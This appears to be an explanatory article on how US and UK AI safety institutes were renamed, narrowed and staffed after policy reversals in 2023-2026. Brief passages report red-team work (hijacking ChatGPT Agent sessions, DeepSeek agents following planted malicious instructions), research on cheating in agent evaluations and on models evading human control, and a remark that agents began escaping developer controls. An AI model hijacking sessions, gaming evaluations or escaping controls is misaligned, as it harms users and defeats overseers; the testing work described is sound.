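# Institutional hysteresis after AI governance reversals

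## What does hysteresis mean for institutions, and which reversals are in question?

Institutional hysteresis is the tendency of public bodies, rules and working habits to keep the marks of a policy after a government has dropped it. The US government's unit for testing AI models is a puzzling case. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its web page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is titled with its third and current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. On the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump cancelled the order that had led to the unit's founding, yet it remains part of NIST, and its tasks still include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and testing their models' capabilities.

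Whether the policy of 2023 ended in January 2025 matters beyond one office. A reversal is a government's deliberate turn against its own or its predecessor's AI policy, and a swing back is a later turn towards the policy that the reversal rejected. If a government can give up oversight and later resume it where it left off, a reversal affects oversight only while it lasts; otherwise, every turn changes what the next government has to work with.

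### From magnets to labour markets

The word "hysteresis" comes from the physics of magnets. When a piece of iron is in a magnetic field, small regions inside it, called domains, line up with the field. Many of them stay lined up after the field is removed, so the iron is now a magnet. Someone who measured only the present field, which is zero, could not tell whether the iron was magnetic without knowing its past. Heat or a field in the opposite direction can undo the effect, but waiting does not.

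A system has hysteresis if its state depends on its past inputs as well as its present ones. When an input changes and then returns to its original value, the state may not return to where it started. A household thermostat works this way by design. If it turns the heater on below 18 degrees and off above 22, then at 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last below 18 or above 22.

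Economists borrowed the idea of hysteresis in the 1980s to explain European unemployment. In the United Kingdom, unemployment never rose above 3.3 percent between 1945 and 1970, but by 1986 it was over 12 percent. On the usual theory, an economy has a "natural" rate of unemployment and returns to it once a shock has passed. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, proposed that the shock moves the natural rate itself. In their account, firms bargain over wages with insiders, the people who already have jobs, and not with the unemployed. A recession turns some insiders into outsiders. The remaining insiders then bargain for wages that protect their own jobs and have little reason to accept the lower wages at which firms would rehire the others, so the jobs do not return when the recession ends.

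*Hysteresis in Unemployment* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986), published later that year, adds a second mechanism, which is that people who have been out of work for a long time put much less downward pressure on wages than people who lost their jobs recently. Both mechanisms have plausible counterparts in a government office. Those who stay after a change of policy decide what the office does next, and a specialist who left two years ago is probably harder to bring back than one who left last month. This analogy is thinly supported, because the economists had about a century of unemployment figures, while government AI testing units have existed for about three years.

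### Lag, path dependence and irreversibility

Lag is slow adjustment that ends in the same state whatever the path was. For example, a thermometer carried from a cold porch into a warm room takes a few minutes to reach the room's temperature, and after that its reading is the same as if it had never been on the porch. Lag is not hysteresis, although the Greek root of "hysteresis" means lagging behind and some engineers use the word for both.

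Hysteresis is hard to distinguish from a slow lag in data. Blanchard and Summers estimated how much of one year's unemployment carried over into the next, and got 0.93 for the United Kingdom and 0.90 for the United States. Taken literally, a figure of 0.93 means that half of any shock has faded after nine or ten years and nearly all of it fades eventually, which is a very slow lag. But they noted that much of the persistence came from rare jumps in the level around which unemployment moved, and they doubted that the data could show whether past unemployment had caused those jumps. Their working definition of hysteresis, "a very high dependence of current unemployment on past unemployment", is therefore looser than the physicist's. Anyone who studies a testing unit a year or two after a reversal has the same trouble. A unit short of staff in 2026 may be recovering slowly, or it may have settled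 at a lower level, and its staffing at a single point in time cannot show which.

Path dependence is the broader idea that earlier events limit or favour what can happen later. Its best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985. Typists learned the layout, firms bought machines that typists could use, and each choice made the next one more likely. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed that the layout was inferior to its rivals, but not that it persisted. W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model showed that when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, a few chance choices early on can decide which of two competitors takes the whole market. In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are, partly because competition does less to weed out bad arrangements,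 and partly because people in power often write rules that their successors will find hard to undo. Hysteresis is a kind of path dependence in which a condition changes and is then restored, or something close to that. QWERTY doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody removed whatever first favoured the layout and then put it back.

Strict irreversibility is a stronger condition than hysteresis. If someone burns the only copy of a letter, no later effort recovers the text, but a magnet loses its magnetism in a strong enough opposing field. Unemployment can behave in a similar way to the magnet. It rose in the United States after 1929 and stayed high for a decade, but Blanchard and Summers point out that it then fell drastically in 1939 and 1940, mostly because demand in the economy rose. Likewise, a part of AI oversight that has not come back by itself may still return with more effort.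 How much effort it needs is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a team of testers and a habit of publishing reports.

### What happened between 2023 and 2026

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI on 30 October 2023. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). In February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of its institute, UK AISI. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the American institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) told its staff and partners would stay within NIST. Trump partly reversed course on 2 June 2026 with the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which provides for voluntary government access to some of the most capable models before their wider release.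 On 29 September he instructed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, followed on 4 October, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. CAISI, the US testing unit, had its third name by 12 October, when that name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

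Biden's order rested in part on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Biden used it to require companies that trained the very largest models to report to the Department of Commerce on their training runs, security and safety test results. He also directed NIST to write guidelines for such tests. Within days, the department announced AISI to help carry out its work under the order.

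An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, it has the force of law if it is properly based on the Constitution or a statute. A president can cancel one with a signature, whereas Congress must pass a new law to repeal an old one, and an agency must usually publish a proposal and take comments before withdrawing a regulation. A separate introduction by the Congressional Research Service calls executive orders flexible and powerful but impermanent, because a later president can generally revoke them. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda with a single order, by the White House's later count. Seven weeks earlier, Leicht (2024) had warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that Biden's AI order was at risk, and with it the power and reach of AISI.

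Rescinding Biden's order left in place what agencies had done under it. Three days after the rescission, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 and, in its fifth section, told senior advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The trade publication MeriTalk, in *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*, described this as a mechanism to purge such actions from the agencies, which would have been unnecessary if they had lapsed with the order.

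A government's stance, meaning how strongly it currently favours oversight of AI, can change overnight, but skilled staff, legal authority and trust are stocks, which people build up or run down over time. Anything a policy created that outlasts it is a residue. Even the change of vocabulary in September 2026 left a residue. The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, Stanciuc reports, so the words "artificial intelligence" will stay in those documents for as long as they are in force.

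Residues can also hinder a return. Leicht gives the example of SB 1047, a failed California bill on the safety of the most capable models, which left behind an organised opposition. Its members now know one another and which arguments work, so Leicht expected them to be more effective the next time. The example suggests that a regulation can leave residues even if it is never enacted.

### Two claims that need separate tests

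One claim is that reversing a policy does not restore the conditions that preceded it. Testing this claim means comparing the United States in early 2023, before Biden's order, with the United States in 2025, after the rescission. Washington imposed little oversight on AI developers at either date. The claim holds if some testing units, published reports or technical standards existed in 2025 because of the order. A safety report that a company issued in 2025 counts as a residue of the order only if the company would not have issued it anyway, and some developers had begun such work before the order was issued in October 2023.

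The other claim is that when policy swings back, it does not restore the conditions that existed before the reversal. The evidence is what existed in 2024, was lost afterward, and has still not returned in late 2026.

Evidence for the reversal claim can easily count against the swing-back claim. If every tester had stayed in post through 2025, the reversal would have left a great deal in place, which would have made a return in 2026 easy. If the government had instead closed the unit and deleted its files, Washington would have looked much as it did in early 2023, and the swing back would have had to start from almost nothing. But hostile residues, such as the opposition that Leicht describes, support both claims.

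The swing-back claim is harder to test because the input never returned to its old value. Trump's June 2026 order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), whereas Biden's required reports from some of them. Some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the emphasis has moved from safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. The technology had also changed, and Axios presents the order as a response to models like Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed officials. Nobody can restore the conditions of 2024 in the United States the way a physicist can return a field to exactly zero. Some of the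 difference between the two arrangements therefore comes from a weaker stance and some from stronger models, and only what remains after accounting for those and for ordinary lag counts as hysteresis.

### Conversion and layering

Much of what survives a reversal is altered. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen sorted such changes into four types in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, lawmakers or officials add new rules but leave the old ones in place. In drift, the rules stay the same, but their effects change because the world around them does. In conversion, an existing body or rule is used for a new purpose.

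Mahoney and Thelen also proposed that the likely type of change depends on whether defenders of the old arrangement can veto a change and how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing the rules. Where defenders have a strong veto, opponents tend to work by layering if officials have little discretion, and drift is more likely if they have a lot. Where the veto is weak, displacement is likely if officials have little discretion, and conversion if they have a lot.

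The American case fits this fairly well. Nobody could veto the rescission of Biden's order, and the order's reporting duties were specific, so Trump could remove them. AISI had a broad remit inside an older agency, so a commerce secretary with different aims could redirect it without closing it. Executive Order 14409 looks more like layering, since it repeals none of Trump's 2025 orders and adds a voluntary early-access process on top of them.

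The extent of AISI's conversion is open to dispute. A few days before the renaming, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement, which used a name the government did not adopt, gave the unit largely the same responsibilities as before. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that had wanted the institute to survive, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". On that reading, Lutnick changed little more than the institute's name.

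## What did the renamed safety institutes keep, and what did they lose?

The US testing unit stayed inside NIST and kept its agreements with AI companies, its task force of experts from other agencies, and its budget of $10 million a year. It lost the parts of its remit that dealt with social harms, and by late 2026 it was becoming less independent of the White House. UK AISI dropped some of the same subjects when it was renamed, but it has about eight times as much money.

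| | AISI (2023–2025) | CAISI and CAISSI (since June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home | NIST, with no statute of its own | The same, though staff now also report informally to the White House |
| Stated purpose | Make AI safer through testing, research and guidance | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Risks covered | Misuse, security, synthetic content and known social harms | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, and flaws or foreign influence in adversaries' models |
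| Company agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both of these, renegotiated, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Interagency task force | TRAINS, founded in November 2024 | TRAINS, still active in May 2026 |
| Consortium | More than 280 organisations | Absent from the unit's list of tasks |
| International role | First chair of the network of safety institutes | Opposing foreign rules that burden US companies |
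| Annual budget | $10 million | $10 million |

The second and third names share a column because the unit's tasks hardly changed between them.

### From safety to industry's point of contact

When the Department of Commerce announced AISI in November 2023, it gave the institute a broad job. AISI was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms. Biden's order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". Its other principles covered privacy, workers and civil rights.

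Lutnick announced the second name on 3 June 2025. His statement, on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, described the new centre in its headline as "pro-innovation, pro-science". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found the statement somewhat contradictory because it also promised to hold AI systems to national security standards.

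The department told CAISI to write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, make agreements with developers and test their models. Most of this work would have been familiar to AISI's staff. But CAISI's evaluations were now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That description clearly covers a model that can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software. It less clearly covers a model that might one day resist its developers' control, and it leaves out discrimination and fake images almost entirely.

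Three of the listed tasks concern foreign countries. CAISI was to compare American models with those of adversaries and search foreign models for backdoors and covert influence. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is closer to trade diplomacy than to testing.

The unit soon began the new tasks. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released on 16 June. These are real safety tests that can benefit anyone who uses such models, and they also serve a government that wants buyers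 to choose American products.

### How the third name arrived

The third name almost certainly comes from Trump's order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents across the executive branch. Agencies got no deadline for switching, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks the change, and AI.gov still used the old term on 8 October. NIST switched sooner, last editing its general page on the technology, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September. The unit had its third name by 12 October, so it probably acquired it in the two weeks after the order.

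A simple substitution would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The name the government chose puts innovation before standards, and its abbreviation is only one letter longer than the old one.

The tasks barely changed. SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, reproduced the first items of the 2025 list, and the current NIST page differs from them mainly in replacing "AI" with "SI". The page also no longer names NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which was a partner in developing voluntary standards in the 2025 version. It still offers a "CAISI" assessment and a research post on cheating in "AI agent evaluations".

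The order also did not change which systems the unit may examine. It defines super intelligence by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. As quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that definition covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. It therefore includes film recommenders as well as frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. This could change. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress, and Stanciuc reports that the proposal was to cover whether it should replace the current statutory one. A definition limited to systems that outperform people would suit the name better and might narrow the unit's remit.

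### Who runs the unit

The unit is still part of the Department of Commerce, but its place there is now a less reliable guide to who directs it. In October 2026, Reuters cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

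In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics in the AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), feared that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. Others argued that closeness to the president might bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a tester with the president's attention can get a warning acted on quickly but also has more to lose by delivering an unwelcome one. The unit is also badly placed to resist pressure because it has had no permanent director since the summer, and the head of NIST is filling in.

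The US institute's budget has barely changed. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference entry, gives the institute's initial budget in March 2024 as $10 million, and ABC News reports the same annual sum for CAISI, as the institute is now called. That is a small cut after inflation, and a larger one relative to the work, because the unit now has agreements with more companies and a list of foreign models to assess.

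The consortium fared worse than the budget. By December 2024, AISI had gathered more than 280 companies, universities and civil society groups to help it develop guidelines. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised research agreement. It removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills expected of members, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". Members therefore saw the change of purpose about three months before the institute was renamed.

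### More companies and more tests

AISI signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each promised it access to major new models before and after their public release, and the institute could suggest safety improvements. It then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. UK AISI took part in both exercises, which covered biological, cyber and software-development abilities, and the two institutes published their findings.

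These agreements outlasted the order that led to AISI's founding, and the unit kept using them after its first change of name. In 2025, its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. By combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, they could take over the session about half the time. They could then have impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

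On 5 May 2026 the unit added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these build on the earlier partnerships (those with OpenAI and Anthropic), which the parties had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST did not say which terms had changed, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two companies now promise more or less access than in 2024.

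Developers often give the unit versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed. This matters because a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still have the knowledge to answer them, and a test of the public version would measure the refusals rather than the knowledge. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which AISI set up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. The task force has changed less than anything else AISI built, because it focused on national security from the beginning.

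NIST reports that by May 2026 the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The figure is a running total with no breakdown by year, so it may include work done under the first name, and it combines tests done before and after release. It doesn't show how long the testers had with each model or whether a company changed anything as a result. Still, a unit that had stopped working would not have reached 40, and three more large developers would have had little reason to sign with it.

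This growth happened within the narrower mandate. If AISI had continued unchanged, it might well have signed the same three companies, and some of its testers would also have worked on synthetic content or harms to ordinary users. The reversal seems to have let the national security half of the programme grow while the other half stopped.

Guidance for evaluators also continued. Five days before Trump rescinded Biden's order, AISI published a second draft on managing the risk of people misusing powerful models, which the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised for covering more of the companies in the AI supply chain. A year later CAISI asked for comments on a more technical draft about automated tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In November 2026 CAISSI followed with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven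 Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much access to a model improves what a person can do. Safety researchers most often measure it for dangerous tasks such as making a biological weapon, so the subject is related to AISI's misuse guidance.

NIST lists another recent document, on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation. A unit responsible only for outsiders' misuse of finished products would be unlikely to produce such guidance. The unit may therefore define risk more broadly in practice than its official list suggests, or it may have broadened its definition again in 2026 as AI agents began to escape their developers' controls.

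### Britain changed the name and kept the money

UK AISI began as a government taskforce with £100 million and became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

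That was roughly true of the technical work. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has reported funding of £66 million a year. This is consistent with an ABC News report that the American unit's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In July 2025 the institute and several partners launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. A report it published in December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 advanced models and included work on whether models could evade human control and how people come to rely on chatbots emotionally.

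UK AISI still studies emotional reliance on chatbots, which most people would not consider a security issue, so its new name has restricted its work less than the announcement suggested. The American unit has a narrower programme, although both governments dropped "safety" within four months of each other. Funding and political continuity are therefore better guides than the names to what changed at each institute. The Labour government that renamed UK AISI had been in office since July 2024 and had promised to strengthen it, whereas Lutnick inherited the American institute from an administration whose AI policy Trump had just rejected.

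Britain's institute is legally vulnerable too, because a future minister could cut it back without asking Parliament to repeal anything. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and relies on companies' consent to test their models. In November 2024 Kyle promised a law that would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers, but the government introduced no such bill in 2025.

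### The network loses "safety" too

The institutes also belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Representatives of nine countries and the European Union held its first meeting, which the United States chaired, in San Francisco in November 2024. They agreed to share research and try out common ways of testing models.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The new name describes the network's method but not its purpose, which makes it easier for a government that dislikes the word "safety" to stay. Members still cooperate on technical matters. NIST lists a network publication on key practices and open questions in measurement, and joint work between UK AISI and CAISI. Some members, including Canada and Japan, had kept "safety" in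 their own institutes' names.

The United States mostly lost its leadership role. It convened the network in 2024, but a year later its testing unit had instructions to protect American companies from foreign regulation. American and British testers can still compare methods under those instructions, but it is harder for the unit's officials to lead talks on what a safe model should look like, because another government might turn the conclusions into regulation.

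### Attempts to write the unit into law

The renamings were easy because the American unit exists by administrative decision. Trump's vocabulary order covers only non-statutory documents, so it could not have replaced a name that Congress had written into law. If a statute established the unit, a secretary of commerce would also need Congress's agreement to close it or take away a task that the law required.

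In 2024, before the reversal, a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have made AISI permanent. A House committee approved a bill for a similar body called the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, a name that dropped "safety" while Biden was still president. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so the institute entered the new administration without legal protection.

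The main current attempt to give the unit a mandate in statute is H.R. 9363, a bill in the House of Representatives. It would authorise up to $20 million a year, twice what the unit now gets and about a quarter of UK AISI's budget, but Congress would decide actual spending separately. The bill would also cap hiring, give the unit no power to regulate, and end its authority after five years unless Congress renewed it. Five years would at least take the unit past the 2028 presidential election, the next point at which a new administration might want to abolish it.

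The sponsor of a more generous amendment, worth $100 million, has already withdrawn it. The Great American AI Act, which would also deal with the unit, is still a draft, and its chances depend on a dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. H.R. 9363 has little time left, because any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must start again.

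A law passed in 2027 could easily give the unit a fourth name, because the next Congress may not accept the current one. Giella reports that in December 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, predicted that from the new year Congress would use "SI" only for systems close to superintelligence.

### Protection or concealment?

On one reading, the renaming protected the core work. AISI was closely linked to Biden and to the word "safety", which the new administration disliked, and planned job cuts at NIST early in 2025 had put its future in doubt. Lutnick gave Republicans a reason to keep the unit by presenting it as good for innovation. The testers could then continue the work they did best, and they brought in three more companies. MacKenzie took essentially this view within days of the announcement.

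The opposing view is that the office's survival hid the loss of its purpose. Politicians can cite CAISI as proof that somebody is checking frontier models, even though it has little money and describes its job as helping industry. It also stopped publishing reports on how safely models performed, so the public can no longer judge its work. On this view, closing the office outright might have been better, because the gap would have been obvious and Congress might have felt some pressure to fill it.

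AISI could test models and publish results, but it had no authority to set binding standards or keep a model off the market. The 2025 reversal therefore could not take those powers away, and H.R. 9363 would not grant them. Critics can overstate the second reading when they compare CAISI with a regulator. The Associated Press, for example, contrasts it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff crash cars, publish the data and set binding safety standards.

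The view that renaming protected the American unit assumes that the unit would have closed under its old name, which can't be checked. UK AISI's experience suggests that a government can narrow an institute's remit and still fund its work, so the American unit's lack of funding was a choice rather than a condition of its survival.

On the evidence so far, the first reading is right about testing for national security risks, because the agreements and the task force survived and the method of work is recognisably AISI's. The second is right about the broader purpose. Nobody in the unit is now responsible for finding out whether AI systems treat people unfairly, and its international brief has turned from building common safety practices towards resisting other countries' rules. Conversion therefore describes only part of what happened to AISI, and the loss of its broader purpose was closer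 to removal.

A president who wanted more national security testing could expand it right away by giving CAISI more money and staff, since the contracts and working relationships are in place. But restoring the work on social harms would mean writing a new mandate, rebuilding the consortium's role and persuading specialists to return to a subject that the government had dropped.

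## What happened to the staff and their expertise?

The US testing unit kept most of its staff through the first weeks of the 2025 reversal. Its founding director and a few others left, but the mass dismissals that journalists expected that February mostly affected other parts of NIST. In 2026, the unit lost two directors in about four months and stopped hiring.

### Who left in 2025

AISI was small and new when Trump returned to office. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, describes joining in April 2024 as roughly the fifth employee, on the same day as Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI. AISI had so little money that Stanford University lent Reich, a political philosopher, to the government and covered the cost. Reich left on 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration. Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director, who had overseen the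 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in early February that she was leaving, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

New federal employees usually serve a probationary period of a year or two, during which they have little protection against dismissal. AISI had done most of its hiring in 2024, so much of its staff was at risk. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, noted that a wider federal hiring drive had brought in 250 AI specialists by October 2024. Many of them were presumably in the same position.

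On 19 February 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people, although officials had not settled the number. The dismissals had not yet happened when Axios' *Scoop* (2025) called the institute "gutted", or a day later when Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, judged it "effectively done for".

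On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 2 percent of its roughly 3,400 staff. Axios (2025) and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) both report the figure of 73 and link 42 of those employees to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories. Axios also reports that no technical staff were dismissed. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones, and neither gives a figure for AISI. But a cut this small, with technical staff spared, makes it unlikely that AISI was gutted.

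In a talk dated 11 March, Reich similarly said that the vast majority of the people who joined under Biden were still there in mid-January, and knew of only a few later departures, all voluntary. Reich was by then an outsider and hedged these statements with "to the best of my knowledge". Voluntary departures can also result from the reversal. Reich left partly because of uncertainty about the institute's future, and also wanted to finish other projects during a sabbatical.

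### Two directors and no vacancies

When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, much of NIST had temporary leadership. In *NIST Announcements*, Burkhardt (2025), the agency's acting director, listed acting heads for finance, legal affairs and standards coordination.

The testing unit's leadership became unstable in April 2026, when the White House removed its director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he took over. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall was new to the post when MeriTalk quoted him in May, and he left in July. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to CyberScoop without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November, according to ABC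 News.

Staffing below the director seems to have been more stable. Andrew Kane was the unit's chief of staff in March 2026, when NIST (2026) presented its AI work to outside advisers. Christiano was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, and Transformer reports that many people consider the unit's technical staff some of the strongest in Washington. The administration's plan to move three senior officials to the White House could disrupt this stability, but Reuters does not name them, so it is unclear whether they run tests.

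Hiring was difficult from the start. In February 2025 the White House told agencies to plan for no more than one new employee for every four who left, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* still invited experts to apply for federal jobs or guest researcher posts, and *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported the invitation in March 2026. By 30 September, however, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring, though one still took researchers through a National Academies fellowship programme. The page gives no reason, and lack of money could explain the stop as well as policy could.

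NIST's careers page gives no headcount, but Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American unit. The unit's size can be roughly estimated from its funds. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts those funds at about $15 million for 2026, counting part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP's midpoint cost for a technical employee is about $350,000 a year, including overheads. If all the money went to technical employees, it would pay for about 43. Senior researchers cost more, administrative staff cost less and people on loan may cost nothing, so the true number could be higher or lower, but it is probably in the dozens. With 43 people, the six teams would average about seven each, so a few resignations could empty one.

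### Where the leavers went

The few former staff whose next jobs are public stayed close to the subject. Kelly went to Anthropic to lead work on socially beneficial uses of AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* had introduced Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer alongside Kelly. Tabassi went to the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Reich planned to return to full-time work at Stanford that September. These are prominent people, so their moves are weak evidence of how many ordinary testers joined companies, state governments or UK AISI.

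The government can still ask former staff for advice, but it can't assign them to tests, and without a security clearance they can't see classified results. Rehiring them would also be hard. Axios pointed out in March 2025 that some agencies were already asking dismissed workers to come back, and that people with scientific and technical skills might prefer the private sector. IFP puts the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington at about $195,200 and expects the unit to need special pay rules to attract senior researchers. Burns's removal may also discourage people at companies the administration dislikes from applying, and those companies employ many of the people who know most about frontier models.

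Some turnover would have happened without a reversal. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave for family reasons and start a non-profit in California, and called UK AISI his favourite job so far. UK AISI also had an interim director from September 2025. Not every departure from the American unit is therefore evidence of hysteresis, or even a result of the reversal.

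UK AISI could in principle make up for some of what the Americans lost, because the two institutes have agreed to share research and have tested models together. By mid-2026 it was more visible than the American unit. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the Americans. The Americans may have reported theirs privately, and their team is a third the size of UK AISI's, so it should find fewer anyway.

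Expertise can also stay in government and go unused. Transformer reports that the unit apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted access to it, but that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

### Do civil servants usually leave after an election?

Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis used personnel records covering millions of US federal employees between 1988 and 2011 to study turnover. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), they found that presidential elections increase departures among senior career staff. The increase was concentrated at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. They also found some evidence that when top posts are vacant, people one level down are more likely to stay in the hope of promotion.

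Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu reached a different result in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). They matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found that political appointees came and went with the party in power, but civil servants as a whole did not. The two studies are compatible if the effect is limited to senior people in certain agencies, because a change in so small a group would barely affect the total.

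Spenkuch and his colleagues also studied the work of those who stayed, comparing the same procurement officers, who manage government purchases, under presidents of their own party and of the other. Budget overruns were larger when the officer and the president were from opposite parties, by about 8 percent of the average overrun. The researchers attribute this to morale. Testing a model is unlike buying equipment, and AISI's staff were not all Democrats, but the result is a reason not to treat retention as proof that an office works as well as before.

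Neither study covers a year like 2025, when about 317,000 federal employees left and 68,000 joined, according to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau were among the agencies hit hard, and that experts expected the lost expertise to take time to replace. The first wave of cuts affected the AI testers comparatively little.

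### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

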